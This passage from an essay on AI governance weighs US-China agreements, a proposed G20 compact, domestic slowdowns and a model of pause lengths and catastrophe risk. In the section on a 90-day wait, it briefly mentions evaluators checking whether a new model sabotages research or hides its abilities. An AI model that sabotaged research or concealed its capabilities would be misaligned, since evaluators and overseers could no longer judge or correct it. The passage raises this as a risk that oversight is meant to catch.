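Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher whose chapter is also in the collection, explains why companies find it hard to keep high safety standards on their own. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. In 2023, companies sometimes held models back for many months, but in 2025 outside testers had days or weeks with a new model. A common minimum testing period would remove the competitive pressure to shorten testing.

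The two governments could exchange test methods and results without giving each other access to the models. Neither could then be certain the results were genuine, but a country that faked them would gain much less than one that broke a treaty on training. It would save only a few weeks, and it might release a system that failed in its own hospitals first.

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about such measures. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that they had just held their first AI dialogue. At the White House that week, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the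 White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

The published terms don't define an incident or require either side to report one. The channel is therefore closer to the 1963 hotline than to the 1971 duty to report unexplained nuclear events.

On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

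Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. An officer with twenty seconds to approve a hundred targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Another country's inspectors couldn't easily tell such an officer from one who checks each target. In a conventional war, a commander could also gain a real advantage by letting software decide faster than the enemy can.

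A promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons should be easier to keep. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Nobody can verify this either, since satellites can't detect software. But a country whose submarines can retaliate days after an attack gains very little by letting a machine launch within seconds, and a false alarm would harm it too. This is the clearest case in which the survival of deterrence makes a promise credible without inspections. A country that feared losing its missiles would be less likely to keep the promise.

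Governments can also exchange safety research, which matters most if both countries' systems will be dangerous. Gan considers an agreement that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader during a pause. In his example, the added safety makes cooperation more valuable, so the pause can last until about month 25 instead of month 19. Verifying the research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the pause would still last longer than it would without the research requirement, as long as that cost rose by less than 27 percent.

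Britain wants to involve more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

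A G20 agreement could include countries that host data centres or buy AI systems, which a deal between the US and China would leave out. But with so many members, the G20 is likely to agree on vague wording. For example, "independent checks" could mean inspections with access to unreleased models or a consultant's review of a company's own report.

### Slowing down at home

A government that slows its own companies doesn't need another country's consent. It can demand records, question staff and fine a company that lies, so it can verify far more than a foreign inspector could. The main problem is that foreign developers may not slow down.

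Pressure for a slowdown has come partly from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter was mainly about being able to slow down. Without ways to measure progress and check compliance, a government that wanted a slowdown quickly could not reliably enforce one.

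In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported it. The second part, in November, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier developers, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

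The 90-day wait would come when AI starts to speed up its own development. It would give evaluators time to find out whether the new model sabotages research or hides its abilities before it helps design a successor. One such wait would fit within an American lead of four or five months, but a second might not if China kept going at full speed.

In Gan's model, the leader can halt for the full 12 months that the follower needs to catch up. If the leader does this alone and continues safety research, the risk of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent, almost as much as with a mutual pause of the same length. This result also assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes building AGI. Every American laboratory would have to stop, since one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

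The form of the slowdown matters too. Gan tests a rule that makes researchers use the AI model from months earlier, which resembles Amodei's wait. It lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 68 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, the combined risk rises from 80 to 87 percent, because the rule slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up. A rule that the leader spend 5 percent of its computing power on capability research and 25 percent on safety throughout lowers the combined risk to 41 percent.

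Stronger security at American laboratories would allow a longer pause. If it halved the rate at which the follower copies the leader's advances, the leader could pause for about 15 months instead of 12, which would lower the risk to 18 percent. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might, would extend the pause to only 13.5 months.

The United States has so far chosen a much weaker measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the six companies that signed it on 29 September to four layers of safety controls and audits but has no penalties, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House in December gave Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire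 outside auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later, by 31 January 2027.

### The case for not slowing down

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). A company worth over a trillion dollars can easily pay for evaluators and risk assessments that a new competitor may not be able to afford. A compulsory wait also helps whoever is ahead when it begins. If officials can block training, large companies will spend heavily to influence those officials.

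This is a strong reason to apply the rules only to the most capable models and to keep company staff out of the agency that enforces them. It isn't much evidence about the danger, since a company can profit from a rule that is also necessary. The plan would also delay Anthropic's own products, though perhaps less than those of a rival about to overtake it.

Trump has argued that winning the race would help address the risks, AsiaOne reported in September. Bessent was more specific after Shenzhen, calling an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A defender does need good AI to find weaknesses before an attacker does. But Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race so little that it isn't clear whether they help or hurt. That seems plausible for tests and incident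 reports, but much less so for a long pause.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues that faster development may make war less likely. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments don't know what their rivals' systems can do or how those rivals would react in a crisis. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers clashed over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a slow approach to AGI would prolong the uncertainty and could leave the world with many secret, unreliable systems that are almost AGI.

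Kreps also expects AGI to help once it arrives. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and rivals that used similar simulations would be less likely to misread each other. She wants states and companies to build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them, rather than have the United Nations run a single system.

Her argument depends on transparency as well as speed. She assumes that governments can observe one another's AI test scores and the scale of their training, and admits that a country may be at a disadvantage if it discloses more than its rival. A race encourages secrecy, so it could bring speed without transparency. She suggests tracking compute, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, and the same methods could verify a pause. A pause at a known level of ability might then reduce uncertainty more than a race would.

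Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. A 90-day wait would add little to such a long period of uncertainty. Her nuclear precedent also has another explanation. The most dangerous crises became rarer as both superpowers acquired forces that could survive an attack. If those forces survive AGI, uncertainty about a rival's AI should be less frightening than uncertainty about its bombers was in 1950.

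Delaying AGI also delays any cures it might find for diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 6 million more deaths, or 0.07 percent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. Plan A's ten-year delay would have to cut it by about 0.7 points.

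Someone who accepts the AI experts' median estimate of 3 percent could easily believe that a ten-year delay, used carefully, would remove a quarter of the risk. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is right, a ten-year delay would not be justified even if it removed the risk completely, and a one-year delay would have to remove about a fifth of it. The benefits people would lose also depend on the rule, since a limit on new frontier models would still let hospitals and drug companies use existing ones.

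The last objection is that China would cheat. Kreps suggests Beijing might see secrecy as a way to gain a first-mover advantage, and its record on military hotlines isn't encouraging. China could also use a pause to build up its chip industry, which Bessent thinks is many years behind, and nearly close the American lead in computing power.

Beijing can make similar complaints. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. It also tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. Neither government should sign a treaty that depends on the other's good faith. Their distrust is a good reason to keep a pause short, so that a country that cheats has little time to gain an advantage. It is a weaker objection to sharing incident reports, since a country learns more from an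 unreliable report than from none.

### Choosing between them

| | Treaty limits | Shared standards | Slowing down at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to verify | Chips, training runs and, eventually, research | Test results, reports and military procedures | Companies' conduct at home |
| What a cheat gains | Months of progress on a paused rival | Usually a few weeks, or less embarrassment | Customers, while foreign rivals gain time openly |
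| Who has to agree | The United States, China and the main chip suppliers | Two governments for a channel, the G20 for the compact | One government |
| Risk removed | Potentially most of the risk from speed | Some accidents and false alarms | A substantial part, if the lead is long enough |

Shared safety standards are the easiest of the three options to defend if nuclear deterrence survives, because they help even if compliance is imperfect. But a government that signed them and did nothing else would leave most of the danger from hurried development in place.

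A domestic slowdown directly reduces the speed of AI development, but it gets riskier as the country's lead over its rivals shrinks. It makes most sense as a limited number of short pauses at dangerous steps, with more computing power for safety work throughout. If nuclear deterrence survives, a slowdown is easier to accept because a country that waits too long no longer risks being conquered.

A treaty could remove the most risk, but it is the hardest option to get. A formal American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Under the most defensible treaty, both countries would pause briefly just before AI becomes dangerous, limit new data centres and do the same safety work. A five-year pause that each side suspects the other of breaking could be worse than no pause, because it might drive development into secret military sites where nobody checks for safety.

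Governments can start on standards and domestic audits now, and treaty inspectors could later use the methods that auditors develop. The White House Accord will be an early test. If auditors that companies have invited can't work out what a training run is for, foreign inspectors in a rival's data centres are unlikely to do better.
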